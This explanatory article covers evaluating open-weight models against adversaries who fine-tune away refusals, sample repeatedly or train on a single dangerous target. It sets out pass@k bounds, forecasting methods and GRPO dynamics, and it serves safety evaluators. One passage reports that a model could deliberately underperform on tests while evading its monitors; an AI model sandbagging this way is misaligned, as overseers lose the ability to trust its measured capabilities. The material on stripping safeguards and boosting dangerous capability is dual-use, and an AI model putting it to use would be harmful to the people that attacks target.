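# Test-time training by adversaries and the evaluation of released model weights

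## What an open-weight evaluation measures and what an adversary can add

A large language model is a program that computes every answer from a very long list of numbers, its weights or parameters, which are set during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers, and people use the model through a chat window or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests). People often call downloadable models "open source". Most of them are only open-weight, because the developer keeps back the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

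Before releasing a model, many developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, lets it make some attempts at each, and reports the share it completed. Each attempt, or rollout, runs from the prompt to the final answer or action. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or training. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the tester stopped early.

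*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a typical case. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with each attempt capped at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performed about as well as the leading closed models of four months earlier. AISI did no elicitation tailored to the open models, so it thinks its setup slightly underestimates them. The size of the underestimate depends on what someone with the weights would do with them.

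### What changes when the weights are public

The developer of a closed model decides who may use it, and can watch the traffic, filter requests, close accounts and take the model down. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use two OpenAI releases to illustrate how open-weight models differ. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI cannot recall those copies, and external safety filters help little because whoever runs the model can switch them off.

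Some companies host a model and let customers train it without giving them the weights. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service called Tinker, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that hosted training has more potential for misuse than an interface without training but less than published weights, because the provider can monitor use and revoke access. Tse and colleagues add that customers have also used hosted training to override the safeguards of closed models. So adversaries can train some closed models too, but the provider may notice and can refuse further runs.

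### Training a finished model further

Most of a model's cost comes from pre-training, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Someone who downloads the weights gets the result of pre-training for free and pays only for whatever they do with the model afterwards.

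Later training takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer shows the model examples of good answers and adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and the weights are adjusted to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. The reward often comes from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an attempt succeeded or how good it was. For example, a verifier can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run a program the model wrote. The reward can be binary, recording only pass or fail, or graded, so that it also measures partial progress.

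To use supervised fine-tuning, an adversary needs good answers to imitate, which they won't have for a task nobody has shown them how to do. For reinforcement learning, they need only a way to recognise success or progress towards it.

Neither form requires changing every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, called matrices. For each matrix W, LoRA substitutes

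W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. Their inner dimension, r, is the rank. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an add-on of rank 1 contains 8,192 and one of rank 32 about 262,000.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, training a small LoRA add-on worked as well as training all the weights, even at rank 1. The paper's explanation is that a reward carries very little information. In one experiment the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which comes to about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt, and the rank-1 add-on for that model had three million adjustable numbers to hold them. Training all the weights usually takes around ten times as many chips as running the model, whereas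 LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. The reinforcement-learning experiments used models with about eight billion weights, which is small by present standards, so the result may not hold for larger models. If it does, anyone with the hardware to run a large model at scale has most of the hardware needed to train it with LoRA.

### Four things an adversary can do with the weights

A harmless example helps distinguish the possibilities. Suppose someone wants a program that performs a particular matrix calculation on an Nvidia H100 graphics chip in less than 1,371 microseconds, which was the best human time in a public programming contest. They can easily check a candidate by running it, confirming that the output is right and timing it. Writing this program is their target task, meaning the single task they want completed, as opposed to writing fast code in general. They download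 an open-weight model and ask for the program, but the one it writes is far too slow.

If the developer had trained the model to refuse requests for this kind of code, the person could train it further until it complied. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did the equivalent to gpt-oss and reduced its refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero while preserving its other abilities. Sometimes asking again is enough, as AISI found with the occasional refusals of the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. But removing refusals only exposes abilities the model already has, so the resulting program is no faster than one it could already write.

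An adversary can make more attempts, for example by asking the model for a program ten thousand times, timing each result and keeping the fastest. The weights do not change, so if the attempts are independent, the last is no more likely to succeed than the first. Success depends on whether the chance per attempt is high enough for the number of attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts by an unchanged model succeeds. More elaborate schemes paste the best earlier programs into the next prompt, which improves the prompt but does not change the weights.

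In training across the field, the person collects thousands of other problems about speeding up code, trains the model on them, and only then gives it the target task, hoping that general skill carries over. Malicious fine-tuning is the counterpart for a dangerous field, where someone trains a released model further to make it as capable as possible. Developers use it to estimate the worst case, as Wallace and colleagues did for biology and cybersecurity before OpenAI published gpt-oss.

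*Training on the target task itself.* Here the person trains the model only on the target task. The model attempts the task, the verifier times each program, training shifts the weights towards whatever produced the faster ones, and the altered model tries again. This is test-time training, which means updating a model's weights while it works on a particular task, using that task or close variants as training material. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with repeated attempts without training, using gpt-oss-120b on the contest task, which comes from a real contest. The best program from 25,600 attempts by the unchanged model ran in 5,390 microseconds. The same number of attempts with training along the way produced one that ran in 1,161 microseconds, and the researchers put the cost of a run of that size at around $500.

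An adversary can combine all of these and can rely on others for some of the work. Tse and colleagues stress that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A team can also publish a model trained across a dangerous field. Repeated attempts and target-task training, however, have to be done again for each new target. This limits them as a mass threat but gives little protection against an adversary with only one target.

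Keeping the four apart also helps readers interpret what developers publish. Thinking Machines describes a fine-tuning study meant to elicit the worst-case capabilities of its open-weight Inkling models. It trained variants that complied with harmful requests, and these provided no new help on the dangerous tasks in its tests. This is useful evidence about removing refusals, but much weaker evidence about a model that someone has trained to be better at the dangerous work, in general or on one task.

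### Why training on the target is so unlike ordinary testing

An ordinary evaluation measures how well a model does on tasks it has not seen. Evaluators therefore take care to keep test questions out of the training data, since a good score on questions the model has already studied is little evidence of how it will do on others. An adversary only needs the model to do well on the adversary's own task, and so trains it on that task directly, which would invalidate an ordinary evaluation.

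The model's average performance hardly matters to this adversary, who needs only one good answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues make the same point about scientific discovery, where the trained model can have a very low average reward as long as it reaches a new best result once. In the speed example, one fast program is enough, however many of the other attempts crash. The trained model may no longer be able to handle French or write any other program, but the adversary can save the fast program and delete the model. An evaluator who rejects a version of the model because its general scores fell, or who reports its average success after training, is applying a standard that suits a product.

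Target-task training also changes where the training data comes from. Casper and colleagues observe that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they leave open whether obtaining the data would hold an attacker back. In target-task training, the model generates its own data by attempting the task, so the main constraint becomes the verifier, which the adversary has to consult thousands of times.

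The speed example is easier for the adversary than many dangerous tasks would be, because timing a program is quick and nobody notices. If an attempt can be tested only in a laboratory, or against a live network that people are defending, each check may be slow, expensive or conspicuous, and there may be no partial score to learn from. Most of the direct evidence on target-task training comes from mathematics and programming, where checking is easy. It shows that the method can work under those conditions, but not that it would work as well on a dangerous task, and results will differ from task to task.

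### A curve instead of a score

All four actions require resources. The adversary budget is the money, computing power, time and skill that evaluators assume an attacker will use. For a given target task, S(b) is the chance that an adversary with budget b completes the task at least once, using the best mix of the four actions for that budget. The success-versus-spend curve plots S(b) against b. It never falls as b increases, because an adversary with a larger budget can always follow the plan of one with a smaller budget and leave the rest unused.

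A single test score is one point in this picture, usually near the left-hand edge, where the released model gets only a handful of attempts. It may lie below the curve, since the evaluator may not have found the best way to use those attempts. Che and colleagues (2025) explain the general reason in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Tests that vary only the input can establish no more than a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, because nobody can search all possible inputs and some attackers can also change the model. Two models can score zero on the same five attempts and have quite different curves. One may stay at zero for any sum a plausible attacker could raise, while the other begins to climb at a few hundred dollars. The developer of a closed model can keep most users near the left-hand edge by limiting their use, but once the weights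 are public, the adversary decides how much to spend.

AISI has plotted something close to part of such a curve. It set models a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network and measured the average number of steps completed against the tokens spent, up to 100 million per run. A full run cost about $46. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and more tokens, within the limit tested, did not get it past the obstacle. The plot shows steps completed instead of the chance of finishing. It also covers only longer attempts by an unchanged model, so it doesn't show whether training on the obstacle would have got the model past it. AISI could not tell from the plot whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Wallace and colleagues assumed a much larger budget, with an adversary able to spend millions of dollars on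 computing.

Developers have accepted much of this reasoning in principle, but their practice lags behind. OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testing should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify a model, including fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues want open weights judged by what a well-resourced actor could extract from them through fine-tuning, and ask developers to consider a distribution of possible downstream variants. Target-task training complicates this by adding variants that need to exist only for a single run. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation approaches for open-weight models and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

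Even a carefully measured curve covers only the methods and prices that existed at the time. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and the training method that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used on it appeared the following year, so the people who tested the model before release could not have tried it. When a new method makes a closed model more dangerous, its developer can test again and tighten access. The developer of an open-weight model can also test again, but the copies already downloaded will stay in use.

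## Reading a score of zero

If a model fails all twelve attempts at a task, it may still be able to do the task, and the evaluator can work out how high its success rate could be.

### What a run of failures rules out

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose the attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less often that happens. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a run of failures less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the solution of

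(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Twelve failures give an upper bound of 22%, and thirty give 9.5%. For a large number of failures n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 1 in 1,000. AISI paid $46 for a full run of its simulated network attack, and at that price 3,000 runs would cost about $138,000 for a single task.

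Published tests fall far short of that number. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) collected the attempt counts from several older system cards, the safety documents in which developers describe their tests when they release a model. The table adds more recent cybersecurity tests and shows what a score of zero on each would rule out.

| Model and tester | Attempts per task | Upper bound after zero successes |
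|---|---|---|
| o1, British and American AI safety institutes | 10 | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic | 30 | 9.5% |
| o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI | 16, reported as pass@12 | 17% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI | at least 12, reported as pass@12 | 22% or lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | 30 | 9.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | 10 | 26% |
| GPT-5.5, AISI (32-step network attack) | 10 | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 and other open models, AISI (short tasks) | 5 | 45% |

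Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt in the tests listed here, so Anthropic had no scores of zero to interpret. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's network attack in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten attempts 11% of the time, so with slightly worse luck GPT-5.5 would have scored zero and been recorded as unable to complete the attack.

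Some reports do not give the number of attempts. The security firm Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once and none in the hardest tier of another test. It does not state how many attempts the model had at each challenge, so readers cannot put an upper bound on the model's success rate in the hardest tier.

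An adversary can use the same formula from the other side. For a single task,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The next table compares an evaluator who makes 12 attempts with an adversary who makes 25,600, the number Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave the unchanged gpt-oss-120b in the programming contest.

| True success rate | Evaluator sees zero in 12 attempts | Adversary succeeds at least once in 25,600 |
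|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 28% | almost certain |
| 1 in 100 | 88.6% | almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.8% | almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 2.5% |

If the true success rate is 1 in 1,000 or lower, the evaluator will almost always see twelve failures, while the adversary's chance of success can be anywhere from near certainty to almost nothing. Twelve failures are therefore little help in judging what this adversary could do. They aren't evidence that the adversary will succeed, either, because the true rate may be zero, in which case the unchanged model will fail however many attempts it makes.

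### A zero on a benchmark and a zero on a task

If a model fails all 12 attempts at each of 35 tasks, the 420 failures lower the bound on its average success rate across the tasks to 0.7%. The bound for any particular task stays at 22%, because only 12 attempts were made at it. A benchmark with 34 impossible tasks and one that the model completes a fifth of the time would still produce 420 failures in 7% of evaluations. An adversary whose target resembles that one task would need only a handful of attempts.

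A reader can also make the opposite mistake when the benchmark score is above zero. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 tasks on any one attempt, and it gets 12 attempts at each, it will fail every attempt on about 28 of them. A reader who concluded that the model cannot do those 28 tasks would be wrong about all of them.

For a whole benchmark, pass@k is the average of the single-task values, so

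benchmark pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)^k,

where pᵢ is the success rate on task i. Differences in difficulty make this grow much more slowly than the single-task formula would suggest. For example, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that repeats OpenAI's figures, covers a test of analysing programs without their source code. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had a success rate of 55.9%, four attempts would have been enough for 96%. Most of the tasks left over after the first attempt must have been far harder for the model than the average.

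Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how the failure rate falls over many more attempts. On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a benchmark, the easy tasks are soon solved, so the unsolved share comes to depend on the hard ones. If the number of tasks with success rate near p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is small, the unsolved share after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−b), a power law. With b = 0.3, an adversary needs ten times as many attempts to halve the unsolved share.

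*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives this by substituting z = pk. As k grows, the chance of k failures, (1 − z/k)^k, approaches e^(−z), so only tasks with success rates around 1/k or below still contribute. Schaeffer and colleagues found the pattern in data on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that models normally refuse. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its unsolved share of the harmful requests fell faster than a power law because it eventually complied with every request, leaving no tail of very hard cases.

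The power law can estimate how many tasks of a certain kind a patient adversary would solve, but not which ones. If the adversary has only one target, the chance of success still follows the exponential curve for that target, and its p is unknown.

Wallace and colleagues extrapolated a benchmark curve of this kind for gpt-oss. They used professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are security exercises where the solver has to find a hidden string of text. They fitted the formula

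pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

to the measured scores and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. In their account α captures correlation between attempts, which makes extra attempts less valuable. A mixture of easy and hard challenges would flatten the curve in the same way even if the attempts were independent.

The formula also rises to 100% as attempts increase, for any positive p and α. This assumes that enough attempts will solve every challenge, which can be badly wrong. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) analysed public records of 10,000 attempts by Llama 3 70B at each of 140 competitive programming problems, and 87 of the problems were never solved. Wallace and colleagues call their own estimate naive, and 367 is best read as "in the hundreds".

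Whether an attacker could make hundreds of attempts depends on the setting. Wallace and colleagues think it may be feasible for well-resourced actors working in a sandbox, for instance searching open-source code for vulnerabilities, but that needing so many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay unseen on a live system. Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish environments that an attacker can reset from "stateful" ones that record earlier actions, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures. They allow the attacker one attempt in a stateful environment. They add that an attacker may be able to practise on a copy first, so the deterrent is weaker for anyone who can build a good one.

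### Predicting rare successes from a small sample

Thousands of attempts per task are expensive, so evaluators would like to make a few and predict the rest. The standard estimate of pass@k from n attempts with c successes is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One success in 16 attempts, for example, gives a pass@12 of 75%. The formula works only for k up to n, and with no successes it returns zero for every such k. Going beyond n requires an assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks.

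In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters. They fit the parameters to the success counts and use the fitted distribution to predict pass@k for large k. They always make the next attempt on a task with the fewest successes so far, because extra attempts at easy tasks add almost no information about pass@k at large k. Their predictions were closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem than those from the earlier methods they tried. The most common of these methods, fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, often predicted pass rates above 100%.

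One simulation used 256 attempts spread over 64 problems to predict the result of 1,000 attempts at each, with a typical error of about a quarter of a percentage point. This was a favourable case, since the simulated difficulties came from a uniform distribution, which is itself a beta distribution.

Singh and Singh show how much such a forecast depends on the assumption. With 16 attempts per task, a task the model can never solve looks almost the same as one it solves, on average, once in 1,000 attempts. Over 1,000 attempts the two are very different, because the model has a 63% chance of solving the second at least once. The evaluator has to run more attempts per task to remove the ambiguity, since adding more tasks with 16 attempts each doesn't remove it.

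Testing Llama 3 70B on an unlimited number of competition mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each, would still leave a range of 0.003% to 7.6% for the share of problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The real figure was 3.1%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range would have narrowed to between 3.08% and 3.19%. Across the four combinations of model and benchmark studied, the upper end of the range at 16 attempts was between about 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lower end.

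They also tested the beta method on data equivalent to 64 attempts per task. In three cases it overestimated the unsolved share by 6% to 43%. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved, when the best estimate was about 0.2%. The error came from a single problem that the model solved 13 times in 10,000, while it solved all the others more than a fifth of the time. A smooth curve fitted to the easy problems did not account for the hard one. This failure is especially concerning for safety evaluators, because a dangerous target task may well be an outlier in its benchmark.

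In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, studied the related problem of whether any of a very large number of differently worded requests would get harmful information out of a model. For each request in a small sample, they computed the probability of a specified harmful answer, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low.

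That is good enough to be useful, but it doesn't predict whether a thousandth attempt at one hard task would succeed. It also requires a known answer. A model assigns a probability to any given text, so an evaluator can compute how likely the known answer is without ever seeing the model produce it. The evaluator can't do this for a task that nobody has solved.

Another approach is to train a model to produce the rare behaviour more often, so that evaluators can study it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for this and finds that no earlier training method beats a simple baseline. The baseline samples until the behaviour appears, then fine-tunes the model on those samples. It needs some examples of the behaviour, so an evaluator who has none cannot use it.

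Forecasts from a few dozen attempts per task can give a fair idea of the average on a benchmark where the model already solves some tasks. If a single task has no successes, the attempts provide little more than the 3/n bound on its success rate. An evaluator with a fixed budget would do better to concentrate it on the most worrying tasks that still show zero than to spread it evenly.

### Zeros that come from the test

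Singh and Singh point out that p is a property of the whole test, including the prompt, the limits and the scoring. The 22% bound therefore applies to the model in that setup, and an adversary may have a better setup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its capability scores as lower bounds for this reason. Evaluators can often tell whether the setup caused a zero by reading the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote, the commands it ran and their results.

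Refusal is usually the easiest cause of a zero to spot, since the model declines or gives a general answer that omits what the question asked for. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to comply and to do better in biology, it beat the human expert baseline. With Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes to get an upper limit, which raised one biology score from 63.33% to 90.00%. Testing a version trained not to refuse is more direct and, for open weights, more realistic.

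Signs of weak tools include malformed commands, unread error messages and repeated steps. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss never refused in their cybersecurity tests, and that most of its failures had little to do with security, such as trouble with the format of tool calls. On their simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The basic software they put around the models may explain some of this, since they cite other work in which more elaborate software improved results. Wei and colleagues saw agents get stuck repeating a command, and allowing more steps often doesn't fix this.

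When a time limit is too short, the transcript breaks off while the model is still making progress, or ends in a hurried guess. gpt-oss wasted time on long commands, misjudged its tools' timeouts, and dropped promising approaches too early. An evaluator can check whether the limit was too short by raising it and rerunning the test. When Wei and colleagues raised the maximum number of interaction rounds from 10 to 30, success rates rose significantly on three sets of security exercises, though each further increase helped less.

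A broken task produces zeros for every model, however capable. Typical faults are a missing file, a server that never responds, or a scoring program that rejects a correct answer. Wei and colleagues removed 10 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark of high-school security exercises because they were unsolvable. Having a person complete each task before the test would catch most of these faults.

Reading the transcripts doesn't always explain a zero. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, Astra scored 0.0%, although the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. A version trained not to refuse also scored 0.0%, so refusals probably don't explain the result. The transcripts showed that the name of a setting in the test environment gave away how many of the candidate proteins were correct, but a leak like that should raise scores. OpenAI is retiring the test.

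Deliberate underperformance is even harder to detect. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors detecting it. The transcript of such an attempt might look just like that of a real failure.

### When the model changes between attempts

Every bound and forecast above assumes that the model stays the same from one attempt to the next. Kazdan and colleagues state the assumption openly and exclude even methods where an unchanged model learns from feedback on its earlier tries. An adversary with the weights can go further and train the model between attempts. The relevant measure is then discovery@k, the probability of a first success within k attempts when the model may change between them. If p₁ is the success rate on the first attempt, and pₜ is the chance that attempt t succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed,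 then

discovery@k = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ).

If every pₜ is the same, this is pass@k again. Suppose, for illustration, that the success rate starts at 1 in 100,000 and training doubles it after every thousand attempts. After 8,000 attempts, the adversary has a 92% chance of at least one success, compared with 8% for the unchanged model. Training can also make the model worse at the task and lower the adversary's chance. The evaluator's failures bound only p₁, and even 300,000 of them would not establish how the later rates might change.

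## When training by reward alone works from rare successes

An adversary who trains a model on a target task hopes that its success rate will rise between attempts. If the verifier reports only pass or fail, whether it does depends mostly on how often the model already succeeds.

### How a group of attempts changes the weights

The standard method for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It repeats four steps:

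1. The model makes a group of G attempts at the same task.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program computes each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

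If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. The same happens if all eight succeed.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with k successes in the group the update is exactly

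σ(s₊ − s₋), where σ = √(k(G − k))/G.

Here s₊ is the average direction in which moving the weights makes the successful attempts more likely, and s₋ is the corresponding direction for the failed attempts. The factor σ is largest when half the attempts in the group succeed and zero when they all succeed or all fail.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group get the same result with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, and the group then gives no update. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, this happens in 94% of groups of 64. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no update, and with groups of 64, 17% would give none.

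Some variants of GRPO discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward and sample replacements, which doesn't help with a task the model never solves. Others compare each reward with a fixed number instead of the group's average, so a group of failures does change the weights. That makes the model less likely to repeat what it has just tried, without favouring any particular alternative.

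### How long a rare success takes to grow

The simplest model of the process has a single adjustable number θ, with the success rate given by the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of this function is dp/dθ = p(1 − p). Gradient ascent moves θ at a speed equal to the slope, so dθ/dt = p(1 − p), and multiplying the two gives

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

While p is small this is close to p², and the solution is 1/p = 1/p₀ − t, where p₀ is the starting rate. The success rate hardly moves for most of the run, then shoots up at about t = 1/p₀. A success that starts out ten times rarer takes ten times as long. (The unit of t depends on the step size, so only the ratios mean anything.)

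Dividing by the standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) in a large group, changes the equation to dp/dt = (p(1 − p))^(3/2). The time to take-off falls to about 2/√p₀. If p₀ is 1 in 10,000, take-off takes about 200 units of time instead of 10,000.

This improvement assumes groups large enough that most of them contain a success. When p is far below 1/G, almost every group that contains a success has exactly one, and the average update is about p√G instead of √p. Division then speeds up the early phase by a constant factor of √G, which is eight for groups of 64, and making success ten times rarer again makes that phase about ten times as long. Division still helped in Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 one-parameter problems with groups of eight. The hardest quarter of the problems reached an average success rate of 99% in 150 steps, compared with 88% without division.

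A real model chooses among many possible answers, which can slow training further. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three options that earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, which the model initially chooses 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. Ordinary gradient training drifts towards the second-best option and needs more than 7,000 steps to get away from it. An adversary with one target and a pass-or-fail verifier avoids this problem because every failure earns the same reward of zero. The problem can return if the verifier accepts something other than what the adversary wants.

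### Counting the groups that contain a success

The equations describe smooth average progress, but a real run depends on whether a few lucky attempts occur. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this using synthetic text puzzles in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. In a typical puzzle, the player has a key and a hammer to open a locked chest. The key usually works but fails a fifth of the time by chance, and in a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. If the lock changes in 5% of games, the hammer becomes the better choice after the key fails twice.

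The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million such games. They varied how often the games showed the switch to the hammer after two failures, from 1 in 23 decisions down to 1 in 23,000, then trained the models further with GRPO and a binary reward. In 53 of 210 runs, the models learned to switch for all nine tested obstacles, in 138 for none, and in only 19 for some. When the games had shown the switch in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, switching did not become common in any of the 90 runs. Training even made it rarer, because the key kept earning rewards.

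One number, which the researchers could compute before training, predicted which runs would take off. It is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt makes the switch and wins:

D = sum over all groups of 1 − (1 − q)^N,

where N is the group size and q the untrained model's chance of such a win on that group's problem. About 35 successful groups gave even odds of take-off, 10 gave odds of one in ten, and 80 gave nine in ten. Counting successful attempts worked less well, since a second success in the same group adds little. With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

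Whether runs learned the 1-in-232 switch depended on how many attempts they had. When the researchers gave 20 runs four or eight times as many attempts, 15 learned it, and the count had predicted 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, the count predicts that a run would need about 40 times the original number of attempts to have an even chance of learning it.

For illustration, the 25,600 attempts that Yuksekgonul and colleagues allowed for one programming task could be split into 400 groups of 64. The fitted law gives the chance of take-off as 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D)).

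| Starting success rate | Expected successful groups | Chance of take-off under the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 190 | almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25 | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.6 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26 | below 0.1% |

The third column is not a safe basis for clearing a real model. The largest model in the study had 85 million parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many. Size made no detectable difference within the study, but a fit to the other settings did not predict the results for a new model size or a lower learning rate. Lower learning rates doubled or tripled the number of successful groups needed. Dividing by the standard deviation raised that number by about half, although the one-parameter equations suggest that it should help.

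The threshold could also be too low or too high, depending on the task and the model. All the successes in the puzzles taught the same habit of trying the other tool. Two successes at a long, complicated task may have little in common, so a model might need more of them. A large model that already knows a great deal might need fewer. A model trained on a single target also sees the same problem in every group, and repetition helped in the puzzles. When each problem came up 64 times, all 10 runs took off, though the count predicted about six. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wanted to repeat the test on OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pre-trained model, but it played too badly to train.

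Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained ordinary models to produce one exact film quotation, using a binary reward. A model that started with a 3.5% success rate showed no visible progress for about 40 steps but ended at 99.9%. Others rose from 0.5% to 10% and from 0.3% to 0.7%, or stayed at zero. The models differed in more than their starting rates, but the dependence on starting rate looks as steep as the theory suggests. The researchers count the run that reached 10% as a failure, but its success rate rose twentyfold, so it could also have ended too soon.

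### What this gives an adversary with one target

Until the first success, every attempt fails, so standard GRPO does not change the weights. The adversary is still sampling from the original model, and discovery@k equals pass@k. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) states that on a single question with a binary reward, this kind of training does no better than repeated attempts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues limit their method to continuous rewards, such as a program's running time, and leave binary rewards to future work. With methods that use partial scores or error messages, the model can begin learning before any attempt succeeds.

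Many adversaries need only one success. At a starting success rate of 1 in 10,000, the unchanged model has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 25,600 attempts, while the chance of take-off under the law is about 1%. An evaluator who trains on such a task with a binary reward and sees no improvement has therefore learned little about this adversary. The relevant result is whether any attempt succeeded during training.

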